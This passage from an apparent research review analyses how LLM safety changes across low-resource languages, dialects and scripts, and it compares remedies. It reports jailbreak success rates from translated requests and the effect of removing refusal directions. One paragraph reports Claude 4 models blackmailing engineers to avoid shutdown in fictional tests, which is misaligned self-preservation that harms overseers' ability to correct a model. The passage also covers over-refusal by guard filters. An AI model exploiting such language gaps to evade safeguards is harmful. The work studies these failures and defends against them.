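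GPT-5.6 Luna's safety score falls by about two points outside English, and Llama 3.1 8B's falls by 44. The score also covers harmless prompts, and incoherent replies lower it, so the 44-point drop does not measure a rise in harmful help. A model that understood nothing would score very badly while doing little harm. Azime and colleagues report that incidental non-assistance was frequent, and they warn that a refusal test which ignores language quality can overestimate safety. Their own scoring rule underestimates safety if readers treat the score as a measure of harm.

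GPT-OSS 20B wrote almost nothing of acceptable quality in the African languages but kept more than two thirds of its English safety score. The judge also lowers the language quality score when a reply is in the wrong language, so some of these replies may have been clear refusals in English. That would fit the Hausa study's conclusion that what a model learns in safety training about what to refuse transfers to other languages more easily than the ability to express the refusal.

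Tools for detecting refusals, like the models themselves, can be unreliable in rare languages. An existing multilingual detector found few refusals of harmful prompts in most of the African languages, and a detector that the team trained on AfriGuard found more. Some of the apparent drop in refusals in rare languages may therefore come from detectors missing them. GPT-5.6 Sol seems more dependable, since reviewers agreed with 87% to 96% of its labels in the three languages they checked.

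Two other candidates for the judge often blocked or failed the judging task itself when the prompt was harmful. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so for 5.2% of harmful prompts in English and 36.3% in the African languages, but for no harmless prompts in either, so it must have recognised much of the harm. Claude Fable 5 rejected 62.9% of harmful and 3.4% of harmless prompts in English, compared with 70.8% and 10.8% in the African languages. In signal detection terms, it became slightly worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones (d′ fell from about 2.1 to 1.8) and much readier to block both (c, its reluctance to refuse, fell from 0.75 to 0.34). Blocking a judging task is different from refusing a user, but in this task the unfamiliar languages did not lead either model to let more harmful prompts through.

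### Afrikaans, Swahili, Zulu and Xhosa

Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, compared English with four languages of southern and eastern Africa on seven commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. They labelled replies by hand as harmful, safe or unrelated. To limit translation errors, they kept only the requests with the best machine translations, leaving 47 single requests and 55 longer conversations.

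With single requests, harmful replies stayed below 10% for every model except DeepSeek, which reached 13.0% in Swahili and 17.4% in Zulu (about six and eight replies). Every model's rate was lowest in English. Language had a clear effect on the type of reply (p < 0.001), but not on whether it was harmful (p = 0.089). The share of unrelated replies changed most.

Marx and Dunaiski take the low rates as a sign that plain translation has stopped working, and compare them with a rate of 83.5% for Swahili that they attribute to Deng and colleagues. That figure probably comes from tests with an added jailbreak instruction. ChatGPT's rate for plain Swahili requests in the same study was 7.9%, so the improvement is much smaller than the comparison suggests.

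The results were different in the longer conversations. The table shows average rates of harmful compliance, first for machine translations sent automatically, then for conversations in which people corrected the opening message and continued the exchange themselves.

| Language | Automated | With human speakers |
|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% |
| Swahili | 62.3% | 63.3% |
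| Zulu | 49.1% | 61.7% |
| Xhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% |

Afrikaans and Swahili each make up only 0.0095% of Common Crawl, yet models complied with harmful requests in Afrikaans at almost the same rate as in English. Afrikaans is closely related to Dutch, so models can probably read it much better than its web share suggests. Zulu and Xhosa, which have even less text online, had the lowest compliance rates and more unrelated or garbled replies. This is the best recent evidence that models comply with harmful requests less often in languages they understand less well.

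No language rose clearly above English, however, so this isn't evidence of a peak. The test left little room for one, because the conversations came from a collection that had already succeeded in English, and with English at 72.7%, no language could exceed it by a factor of more than 1.4. The single requests started low and rose slightly in the African languages, while the conversations started high and fell. The formula A = I × (1 − r) × q predicts this pattern when refusal and comprehension weaken together.

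Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality decides whether such attempts succeed, but their tests with human speakers don't clearly support this. They found correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 between measures of translation quality and harmful compliance, and they cite gains of about 12 points when Zulu and Xhosa speakers took over. However, English rose by 15 points when people took over, though it needed no translation. The human speakers could also adapt to each reply, and they talked to only three models, while the automated averages appear to cover all seven. If bad translation had been the main obstacle, the gap between English and Xhosa should have narrowed when people took over, but it went from 27 points to 30.

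The correlations also don't show whether poor translation or the chatbot's own poor comprehension limits harmful compliance. They are too high to describe single conversations and probably compare averages for a handful of languages. Translation software and chatbots are both weak in languages with little digital text, so translation quality would correlate with harmful compliance even if the chatbot's comprehension were the real limit. Both explanations still imply that the low rates of harmful compliance in Zulu and Xhosa come from lost meaning rather than better safeguards.

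Nigerian Pidgin takes most of its vocabulary from English, while Yoruba, also spoken in Nigeria, is unrelated to English. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) tested six models in both languages. For harmful instructions, the results were the same in Pidgin and English, with 52% refused and 27% successful. For political manipulation, models refused 40% of requests in English, 32% in Pidgin and 12% in Yoruba. They refused only 9% of hateful requests in Yoruba, which the researchers attribute to weak comprehension. That is plausible, but models that understood the requests and helped would also have a low refusal rate.

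### Compliance that keeps rising

In some results, compliance with harmful requests does not fall in the languages the model knows least. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) measured how often Qwen2.5 14B complied with such requests in five languages. The rate was 4.9% in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. These rates appear to fit the simplest view, that safety declines steadily as the model's knowledge of the language declines.

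The top figures are almost too high for that reading. A true compliance rate of 92% would require the model to understand at least 92% of the Tajik requests. Tajik is a form of Persian written in Cyrillic letters, so a model trained on Persian and Russian might understand that many. In that case, Tajik is a near-distribution input for Qwen2.5, much like romanized Bangla for the stronger models in an earlier test. Otherwise, the rate includes confused replies that were counted as compliance because they weren't refusals. In either case, the figures don't show that the model gives harmful help most often in languages it barely understands.

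*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) found that a model can still refuse some harmful requests in a weakly protected language. Gemma 2 9B complied with about 58% of harmful requests in Yoruba. When the researchers removed a refusal direction derived from Chinese, German or Thai, compliance rose above 90%. Many of the model's Yoruba refusals evidently depended on the same internal direction as its refusals in those languages.

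### Agreement in Khmer and Lao

The largest body of evidence for a continued rise concerns sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user whatever the facts. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, tested six open models in 38 languages on 33 topics, from diet to tax evasion. The models wrote nothing. For each prompt, the researchers supplied one reply that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or declined, and computed which of them the model found more probable:

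S(x, y) = (1/N) Σ log P(tᵢ | x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, y is a reply of N tokens, t₁ to t_N, and S is the average log-probability per token. The model counts as sycophantic on a prompt if the agreeing reply has the higher S. The last column covers Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia, which are almost absent from the data that developers use to train models to follow instructions.

| Model | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Almost absent languages |
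|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Shah and colleagues describe this as a collapse of safety training. They used fixed replies so that poor writing couldn't distort the result. This removes the ability to answer (q) from the comparison, but not comprehension. A model that can't understand either reply would, without any bias, pick the agreeing one half the time. The rate would therefore climb from 26% toward 50% if a model stopped understanding the question.

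We can estimate how much comprehension would have to drop. If a model understands a share u of the prompts and agrees with its usual frequency s on those, and guesses on the rest, its measured rate is

us + (1 − u) × 0.5

If s is each model's rate in high-resource languages, Llama would have to understand 57% of the prompts to produce its rate of 35.2%, Gemma 45% to produce 39.2%, and Qwen 20% to produce 45.2%. None of these levels of understanding is implausible for Khmer or Lao in a model of this size. Guessing would also raise the rate by similar amounts on every topic, and Qwen's rate rose by 18.2 points on neutral topics and 19.8 on dangerous ones, while Mistral's rose by 29.0 and 28.8. The researchers interpret these results as a failure to protect users where it matters most.

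Guessing can't explain all of the results, because three models are above 50% in the last column, and several pass 70% on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao. These models do prefer the agreeing reply, though the preference may be shallow. In the published English examples, the agreeing replies begin with "Yes" and repeat much of the user's wording, and language models readily assign high probability to repeated words even in text they don't understand. Scoring the same replies after an unrelated prompt would show how much of the preference doesn't depend on the user's opinion.

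The study also attributes the problem to tokenizers that split words in these languages into many pieces. It measured the splitting in tokens per word, using spaces to separate words. But Khmer, Lao and Burmese are normally written without spaces between words, so the measure counts whole phrases as single words and exaggerates the splitting.

Even if the preference is real, harmful agreement is poor evidence about harmful compliance in general, because a model needs less understanding to agree than to give instructions. It can say "yes, you're right" after recognizing only the tone of a sentence, but to write usable instructions it must know what the person wants and get several steps right. Harmful agreement could therefore keep rising in languages where harmful instructions have already become rare. It would still matter, for instance when someone asks a chatbot to approve a plan for revenge.

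### A faint refusal signal

Another approach looks at activations instead of replies. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, examined Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models. In each language they took the difference between average activations on unsafe and safe prompts, as in the earlier work on a single refusal direction, and compared it with the difference in English. The share of the English signal that remains is

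retained share = (|d_L| / |d_E|) × cos θ

where d_L and d_E are the differences in the other language and in English, the bars denote length, and θ is the angle between them.

Hausa retained 0.97% of the English signal in Qwen2.5. The figure was negative in Llama and Mistral, which means that the difference pointed slightly away from the English one. The figure for Amharic was also negative in Llama, and Twi was at best weakly similar to English, with a cosine of 0.143 (1 means the same direction). Swahili in Llama was the exception, with a cosine of 0.46 and 27% of the signal retained, but in Mistral and Qwen2.5 it also pointed away from English.

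The retained share can be small for two reasons, so a low figure doesn't directly prove that protection disappears in rare languages. The two differences may point in unrelated directions, which could mean that the model recognises harm in Hausa but doesn't connect it to refusal. Or d_L may be short, which happens when the model hardly distinguishes safe from unsafe prompts because it can't read them. A model that knew no Hausa would have a retained share near zero. For Swahili in Llama, a cosine of 0.46 and a retained share of 27% imply that the Swahili difference is about 59% as long as the English one, so both length and direction had changed.

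*Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) argues that the safety signal in these languages can be recovered. It measures the distance between a model's average activations for harmful prompts in English and in an African language, but that distance alone is weak evidence, because activations for harmless prompts would also differ between the two languages. More informatively, pushing activations along the English refusal direction made a model refuse harmful Yoruba prompts without changing its behaviour on harmless ones. If this result holds up in larger tests, the model must already have distinguished harmful from harmless Yoruba prompts to some degree but failed to turn that recognition into refusal.

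### Languages that stronger models can read

Many languages that were once hard are no longer far-distribution inputs for recent large models. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) tested models working as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. The study used 176 harmful task prompts built on 44 scenarios, and an automated user made up to ten attempts at each in multi-turn conversations. The languages were English, Chinese, French, Ukrainian, Hindi, Urdu and Telugu.

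Each language was compared with English by hazard ratio, which compares how likely the next attempt is to succeed when all earlier ones have failed. Of 18 comparisons across three models, 13 showed no clear difference. Gemini 3 Flash was easier to misuse in French, Ukrainian and Urdu, and Qwen3-Next was harder to misuse in Hindi and Telugu. GPT-5.1 showed no clear difference in any language. French has about as much text available as any language except English, so the pattern doesn't follow the amount of text.

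Unlike many others, this study checked comprehension, using harmless versions of the tasks. All three models scored between 69.6 and 79.2 out of 100 on these in every language, and GPT-5.1 did better in Telugu (77.3) than in French (69.6). So the similar rates of misuse can't result from weaker refusal and weaker ability cancelling out, at least not on a large scale. Qwen3-Next in Telugu is a partial exception. It often called the right tools but got results that didn't serve the harmful purpose, so some of its apparent resistance was a lack of skill. The automated user was also a version of Qwen3-Next, and any weakness in its Telugu would have lowered the success rate further.

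The earlier worked example raised the possibility that harmful compliance would jump if a model learned to read a language but had no safety training in it. GPT-5.1 showed no such jump in Urdu or Telugu. Talokar and colleagues couldn't tell whether its refusals had carried over along with its comprehension or OpenAI had included harmful requests in these languages in its safety training.

Government institutes found similarly modest differences in weaker models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026) tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages, using translators and readers from the participating countries, and counted replies as acceptable if they were safe and relevant. On average, 85.1% of one model's replies and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable (the report doesn't say which is which), and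 every language was within about 10 to 15 points of English. However, the two models differed by up to 31 points in Swahili.

The exercise also shows that a model's confusion can affect such figures even when people read every reply. Garbled or invented text was more common in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili, and partway through the institutes added a "not applicable" label for replies that fitted neither verdict. In one French test, a prompt told the model to avoid space travel and then asked it to decode a scrambled question about the moon landing. The model wrongly decoded it as a question about the largest country in the world, and passed because it had not discussed space travel. In Farsi, a model asked about creating malware described ordinary software development without mentioning malware, so a reader can't tell whether it misunderstood the question or deliberately avoided it.

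Neither model officially supports Cantonese, but both read it reasonably well because it overlaps with Mandarin. They seldom answered fully in Cantonese, and one replied in English half the time. Unacceptable replies were no more common than in the English test, but the Cantonese test covered only privacy and intellectual property.

### What each study checked

The table sets the studies side by side, with what each one did to separate comprehension from safety.

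| Study | Languages | Models | Check on comprehension | Shape of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marx and Dunaiski | English and four African languages | Seven commercial models | Separate label for unrelated replies | Slight rise for single requests, fall in long conversations |
| Azime and colleagues | English and ten African languages | Ten in the reply test | Separate label for accidental non-help, harmless prompts | Safety score falls, least in the strongest model |
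| *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* | Hausa | Tuned and untuned versions | Helpfulness and fluency scores | Refusal looks high everywhere |
| *TukaBench* | English and several African languages | Several | Separate label for deflections, harmless prompts | Harmful and deflected replies together increase |
| *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* | English, Nigerian Pidgin, Yoruba | Six | Harmful share of unrefused replies | Pidgin close to English, fewer refusals in Yoruba |
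| *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* | English, Belarusian, Yoruba, Bashkir, Tajik | Qwen2.5 14B | Not separated in the compliance rate | Steady rise to 92% |
| Shah and colleagues | 38 languages | Six open models | None, fixed replies | Rise toward 50%, sometimes past it |
| Oppong and colleagues | Twi, Hausa, Amharic, Swahili | Llama, Mistral, Qwen2.5 | Not separated in the signal | Little signal left, except Swahili in Llama |
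| Talokar and colleagues | English and six others | Three recent models | Harmless versions of the tasks | No consistent effect |
| International Network | Ten languages | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Human readers, "not applicable" label | Mostly within 10 to 15 points of English |

The steepest rises in measured failure come from measures on which a model can score badly without understanding the request. Where testers labelled unrelated replies separately or checked ability on harmless tasks, harmful compliance stayed flat, changed slightly, or fell in the least familiar languages. *The Language Barrier* found in 2024 that harmful replies and failures to follow the instruction increase together, so a rise in a single measure of failure cannot show which of the two has increased.

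None of the newer studies shows harmful compliance rising well above English in a partly understood language and then falling in a barely understood one. The clearest example of this pattern across languages is still the 2023 results for GPT-4, which complied more often in Zulu than in English or Hmong. The newer tests were poorly suited to finding another. Compliance in Marx and Dunaiski's conversations was already too high in English for a peak to stand out, and the three agents that Talokar and colleagues tested could read every language used. None of these studies took a model that refuses nearly everything in English and tested it in languages ranging from ones it reads well to ones in which it fails ordinary questions.

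## Extending safety training to unfamiliar forms

If safety training leaves out a form of writing that a model can read, the obvious remedy is to add examples in that form. The results also help explain the original failure. If the model improves only on that form, the failure came from poor coverage in the training. If it also improves on forms that the training never included, it has learned something more general about harmful requests. If it improves little even on the added form, it probably doesn't understand that form well enough.

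### A classifier for three forms of Bangla

Kabir and colleagues tested language models on prompts in Bangla script, code-mixed Bangla and romanized Bangla. They then trained a classifier, BanglaShield, to label prompts as safe, offensive, harmful or severe before a model answers them. BanglaShield has 237 million parameters, about 130 times fewer than Gemma 4 31B. They trained it on 7,172 prompts, each written in all three forms. Its macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for the four labels, was 87.8 out of 100 on Bangla script, 88.3 on code-mixed text and 84.4 on romanized text.

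On each form, the best language model scored between 41.6 and 43.9. The comparison favors the classifier, BanglaShield, because it had thousands of examples of how the researchers applied the four labels, while the language models had only the labels' names.

Kabir and colleagues also trained versions on a single form, which better tests how much carries over to the others. The table gives macro-F1 on each form.

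| Trained on | Bangla script | Romanized | Code-mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangla script | 87.2 | 39.4 | 76.3 |
| Romanized | 44.7 | 80.2 | 34.6 |
| Code-mixed | 81.2 | 42.9 | 85.9 |
| All three | 87.8 | 84.4 | 88.3 |

Training on Bangla script carried over fairly well to code-mixed text, which keeps about 60% of the original words. Very little carried over between Bangla script and romanized text, even though the classifier started from a model whose pretraining included text paired with versions in another script. The problem here was mostly that the training data lacked the form being tested. Adding the other two forms to the romanized training data raised the romanized score by four points, although the prompts had the same content, so the classifier learned a little that applies across the forms.

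The test is weaker evidence about new kinds of prompt, because every source in the test set also appeared in training. Of the 698 safe test prompts, 576 are product complaints in fixed templates, which a classifier can learn to spot without judging harm. BanglaShield correctly labelled 84.3% of the 108 prompts based on Bangladeshi court records and news reports, but 88 of the 108 are severe, so a classifier that recognised the source and always answered "severe" would get 81.5%. BanglaShield also correctly labelled 78.3% of prompts from a source where no label covers more than 42% of them, so it did learn more than where each prompt came from.

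### Refusals taught in Singlish

In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) added Singlish to the training of a whole language model. They began with SEA-LION v2.1, a Southeast Asian version of Llama 3 8B that had no dedicated safety training. They put harmless and toxic posts from Singapore forums into conversational templates, and GPT-4o wrote refusals for the toxic ones. SEA-LION's replies served as bad examples for toxic prompts and good examples for harmless ones.

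The researchers then compared training methods, using 25,000 samples for each. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs pairs of replies, so it could use only the toxic prompts. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) could also use the harmless prompts because it needs only a good or bad label for each reply. The last column of the table shows d′, calculated here from the two refusal rates.

| Training | Toxic prompts: toxic reply | Toxic prompts: refused | Harmless prompts: refused | d′ |
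|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% | 1.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% | 4.4 |
| DPO | 7.4% | 92.7% | 69.4% | 0.9 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 8.1% | 99.4% | 24.0% | 3.2 |
| Fine-tuning, then KTO | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% | 5.0 |
| Same, KTO on toxic prompts only | 8.4% | 99.3% | 30.6% | 3.0 |

DPO alone made the model refuse most toxic prompts but left it worse at distinguishing toxic prompts from harmless ones than it was before training. A test with only toxic prompts would have missed this decline. Taking the harmless prompts out of the KTO stage raised needless refusals from 1.0% to 30.6%. A developer who adds a dialect to safety training therefore needs harmless examples in that dialect as well as harmful ones.

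Lim and colleagues report a 99% reduction in toxicity, but toxicity fell from 50.5% to 8.7%, which is an 83% reduction. The 99% figure matches the refusal rate. The refusal and toxicity rates add up to more than 100%, so at least 8.3% of toxic prompts got a reply that counted as both a refusal and toxic. Some refusals may have repeated offensive words, since GPT-4o had a list of harmful Singlish terms when it wrote the examples. Scores on general benchmarks fell only slightly, by about 2.9% on average.

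There was also some sign that the training carried over to standard English. On ToxiGen, a set of machine-written English statements about minority groups, toxic replies fell from 19.5% to 5.9%. But the underlying model probably knows standard English best. A model trained with DPO alone, which refused most harmless Singlish prompts, did almost as well (6.1%), so the result doesn't show whether the fully trained model was making better judgements or just refusing more. The study tested no dialect other than Singlish.

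### Languages left out of training

A stricter test is to leave a language out of safety training and then measure safety in it. Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who Bridges Safety?*. They first looked for the parts of a model that produce refusals in several languages, by identifying neurons that mattered for refusing harmful requests but not for ordinary replies and tracing links between these neurons in neighbouring layers. Some links were the same in English and other languages. Setting the activations on these shared links to their average for harmless requests raised Qwen3-8B's rate of compliance with harmful requests on one test from 32.5% to 91.7%. Doing the same to random links hardly changed the rate.

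They then trained Gemma 2 9B on translated harmful requests paired with refusals, updating only the parameters on its English refusal links (under 1% of the model). In each of five runs, they left one language out of the training data and tested the model in that language.

| Language left out | Harmful compliance before | Harmful compliance after |
|---|---|---|
| Nepali | 13.7% | 2.9% |
| Bengali | 13.0% | 7.3% |
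| Korean | 10.2% | 1.9% |
| Hungarian | 9.2% | 4.4% |
| Afrikaans | 4.4% | 2.9% |

Compliance fell in every language, so examples in each language were evidently unnecessary. This is the best evidence here that safety training can teach something that doesn't depend on the form of a request. However, these results cover only harmful requests, and the Singlish study shows how much refusals of harmless prompts can rise without such a test detecting it. The forms left out of training were also whole languages with standard spelling, not dialects or misspelled text.

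The contrast with BanglaShield may be due to the models. Gemma 2 is about 40 times larger and probably represents the meaning of a request in much the same way across these languages. Training on many languages at once may also lead a model to rely on what they share, while a classifier trained on one script can rely on words specific to that script.

The choice of training languages also seems to matter. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* found that refusal directions from well-protected or partly protected languages broadly affected refusals in other languages, but directions from poorly protected languages didn't reliably do so, even in other poorly protected languages.

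### Training on reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with unfamiliar situations rather than unfamiliar language. In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues mainly blame the models' safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat, while the tests had the models act on their own with software tools. Adding descriptions of tools to the existing training, without changing what users asked for, substantially reduced the bad behaviour.

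The researchers also trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in cases built like the tests. This reduced bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the replies also explained the model's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such replies brought it to about 1%. But training on test-like cases did not reduce bad behaviour in separate audits.

A quite different training set, in which users faced ethical dilemmas and the model gave careful advice, worked equally well with about one twenty-eighth of the text. It also produced the best overall result on a separate audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When Claude did not finish by rewriting each reply to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, the rate of bad behaviour was 19%.

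The results of Kutasov and colleagues suggest that training a model on explanations of why requests are harmful might carry over to new forms of language better than training it on many examples of refusals, but they did not test dialects, mixed languages or any other variation in form. Testing this would require training a model on such explanations in standard English and then evaluating it in, say, Singlish. The model might fail there for reasons unrelated to ethics, such as not recognising a word.

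### Training in languages the model can't read

The remedy has worked much less well where the model understood the language poorly. In 2024, *The Language Barrier* described training Llama 2 7B on safety examples translated into ten languages, five of which had little digital text (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian and Urdu). Among on-topic replies, supervised fine-tuning lowered the harmful share from 80.4% to 70.6% in these five languages, compared with 77.4% to 57.4% in the other five. Reinforcement learning with the same material lowered it to 78.0% and 66.0% respectively.

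Even the smaller improvement may overstate the benefit of fine-tuning. In the low-resource languages, only 24.8% of replies were on topic before fine-tuning and 28.2% after. Multiplying each figure by the harmful share gives about 20% of all replies in both cases, so fine-tuning barely changed how often a user would receive harmful text. A model that can't follow a request in Kamba has little basis for learning to refuse it. The researchers trace the problem to pretraining, and *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* lists several later studies that agree.

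Newer models have gained more from this kind of training than Llama 2 did. Azime and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on prompts and replies in ten African languages. Tiny Aya Earth, a multilingual model, improved from 75.5 to 86.8 on a 100-point measure of how well it sorted African-language prompts into safe and unsafe. Its replies changed from confused text that happened to avoid harm to proper refusals or redirections. The other, a Qwen model adapted to African languages, improved when it trained on plain requests and replies, but got worse, even in English, when the examples also made it name the type of harm. Better pretraining could explain the larger gains over Llama 2, but the data and methods differed too.

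### Losing safety through harmless training

Fine-tuning a model in another language can also weaken its refusals, even when the training text is harmless. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) translated 1,000 harmless English questions and answers into eight languages. They fine-tuned six small models on one language at a time, then gave them 440 harmful requests in English and in the fine-tuning language. The table shows how often the smallest model in each family complied with harmful requests before and after fine-tuning.

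| Model | Fine-tuning language | Requests in English | Requests in that language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | English | 30.2% → 65.5% | as left |
| Gemma 3 1B | Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 34.5% → 38.4% | as left |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |
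| Qwen3 0.6B | English | 83.2% → 69.8% | as left |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% → 72.5% | 65.7% → 43.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

Fine-tuning in English also raised compliance with harmful requests in Gemma and Llama, so part of the effect comes from fine-tuning itself. Fine-tuning in other languages usually changed compliance more, whether up or down. Qwen's lower rates probably reflect general damage rather than a gain in safety, because it also complied less with harmless requests. Testing in English is not enough, because fine-tuning the larger Gemma 3 4B in English hardly changed its compliance in English, but after fine-tuning in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese.

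Better comprehension could explain some of the increase. Before fine-tuning, most models complied less in other languages than in English, and Hawkins and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have improved their command of those languages. The two 1-billion-parameter models also complied more in the fine-tuning language when it had more text online. As in the earlier worked example, compliance can rise when a model learns to read and answer better without matching safety training. But better comprehension can't explain why training in Hindi raised Gemma's compliance in English, so refusal must have weakened too.

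The models were small, and each model's maker already listed all nine languages as supported. The study therefore shows more about the effects of further training in a language than about what happens when a model learns one from scratch. The researchers also used strong training settings. With gentler settings, Gemma 3 1B's compliance in English still rose to 44.8% after training in Hindi.

### Checks made when a request arrives

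Developers can also leave the model unchanged and add a check for each request. Some of these checks take little work, such as moving a probe a few tokens later so that it catches misspelled malicious messages. Others depend on how well the model follows instructions. Atil and colleagues instructed six models to check their own replies for harm, and tested this in ten languages. The table shows unsafe replies to plain harmful requests in three of those languages, without and with the instruction. Each figure with the instruction is calculated from the relative changes the study reports.

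| Model | English | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0% → 0.0% | 8.0% → 0.0% | 5.5% → 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0% → 0.0% | 1.5% → 0.0% | 6.0% → 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5% → 6.5% | 38.0% → 29.5% | 33.0% → 17.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% → 11.5% | 54.0% → 59.5% | 45.0% → 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.0% → 8.0% | 15.5% → 4.0% | 39.5% → 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5% → 27.5% | 44.5% → 36.0% | 17.0% → 3.0% |

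The instruction nearly eliminated unsafe replies in the two strongest models, which needed it least. In the three smallest models, it made English replies less safe but often made Bengali and Swahili replies safer. Developers would have rejected it for those three models if they had tested it only in English, but adopted it for all six if they had tested it only in Swahili. The study included no harmless requests, so the instruction's effect on over-refusal is unknown.

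**Translating or restating a request** should help most with near-distribution inputs, because it puts a request that the model already understands into the form that safety training covers. Azime and colleagues tested the same prompts in English and in African languages, which gives a rough upper limit on the gain. Qwen3.5 4B, a small model, scored 36.0 for safety in the African languages and 78.0 in English, while GPT-5.6 Luna had only about two points to gain. Real translations would lose some of this benefit, because the English prompts in the test were the originals, and a weak model would need a separate translator. Translation can also make a filter stop flagging a request, as it did with some of Rastogi and colleagues' image prompts. Ceccatelli and colleagues' instruction to restate unclear speech cut helpful replies to harmless requests by more than two thirds.

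**Asking for clarification** makes sense when a word has two meanings and the user can say which one they intended. It helps less when the doubt is about the user's purpose, because a malicious user can give an innocent answer. The evidence on how much it burdens users is indirect. Gemma asked for clarification more often when Haq and Saldías stated a user's identity, which suggests that a model may ask questions for reasons other than real confusion, and that some users would have to answer more of them than others.

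**Refusing when unsure** has the clearest measured drawback. Kabir and colleagues calculated what would happen if a guard model blocked every Bangla-script prompt it considered unsafe. Average harmful compliance would fall from 35.8% to 19.6% with PolyGuard and 16.5% with IndicGuard, but both would block more than 60% of the offensive prompts that deserved an answer. This is partly due to different rules, since guard models often class insults as unsafe. When the Bangla was written in Latin letters, the same filters would block only about 30% of offensive prompts, mainly because they missed more unsafe prompts of every kind.

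IndicGuard also flagged 10.6% of the safe prompts in Bangla script. In a hypothetical stream of 10,000 messages, 100 of them unsafe, it would catch about 70 of the unsafe messages and block about 1,050 harmless ones, so about 15 of every 16 blocked messages would be harmless. Iraqi speakers faced a similar problem when a filter blocked their questions about everyday words as cyber content.

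## What the findings imply for theories of generalization

Adding examples of a dialect or script to safety training often restores refusals in that form, so missing examples are an obvious explanation for the failures. At least three other explanations are possible. A model may refuse in response to certain words or sentence patterns, it may fail to recognize a harmful request in an unfamiliar form, or it may have learned a rule that only resembles the one its developers intended. The table lists what each explanation predicts and what would count against it.

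| Explanation | Forms the model reads well | Forms it barely reads | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage: safety training left the form out | Refusal weakens if the form was missing | Refusal is weak, but replies are rarely useful | Refusal holds in readable forms that training left out |
| Surface cues: certain words or patterns trigger refusal | Refusal weakens when the cues disappear, even in standard English | Refusal depends on cues that survive, such as borrowed words | Removing the cues leaves refusal unchanged |
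| Limited capability: the model misses the harm | Little change | Mostly confused replies, with some accidental harmful help | The model identifies the harm in a separate test but still helps |
| Misgeneralized goal: the model learned a similar but wrong rule | Competent harmful help | Confused replies | The model could not have refused in that form, even after brief tuning |

Several of these can be true of one model at once.

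### The coverage gap

Wei and colleagues' mismatched generalization is a coverage explanation, and they offered it as a plausible guess. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Intrinsic Ethical Vulnerability of Aligned Large Language Models*, tried to prove something stronger, that safety must fail outside the text that alignment training covers. Their argument starts from a lemma:

supp(D_align) ⊆ X_align ⊊ supp(D_pre)

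The alignment data, D_align, covers only part of what the pretraining data, D_pre, covers. The support of a distribution (supp) is the set of inputs that have some chance of appearing in it, and X_align is the set of inputs in the form that alignment training uses.

The lemma is true almost by definition, because Lian and colleagues define the rest of the pretraining text as "unaligned" and as having no overlap with X_align. It doesn't describe how a model behaves on that remaining text. The lemma holds equally for two models trained on the same refusals in standard English, even if one refuses harmful requests in every form it can read and the other refuses them only in standard English.

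Inputs outside the alignment data contribute nothing to the gradient, the direction in which alignment training adjusts a model's weights. Lian and colleagues conclude that alignment has no effect on how the model responds to those inputs. But a model uses the same weights for every input, so an adjustment computed from English examples also changes its replies in Bengali. If training affected only the inputs it included, no model could answer a question that was not in its training data.

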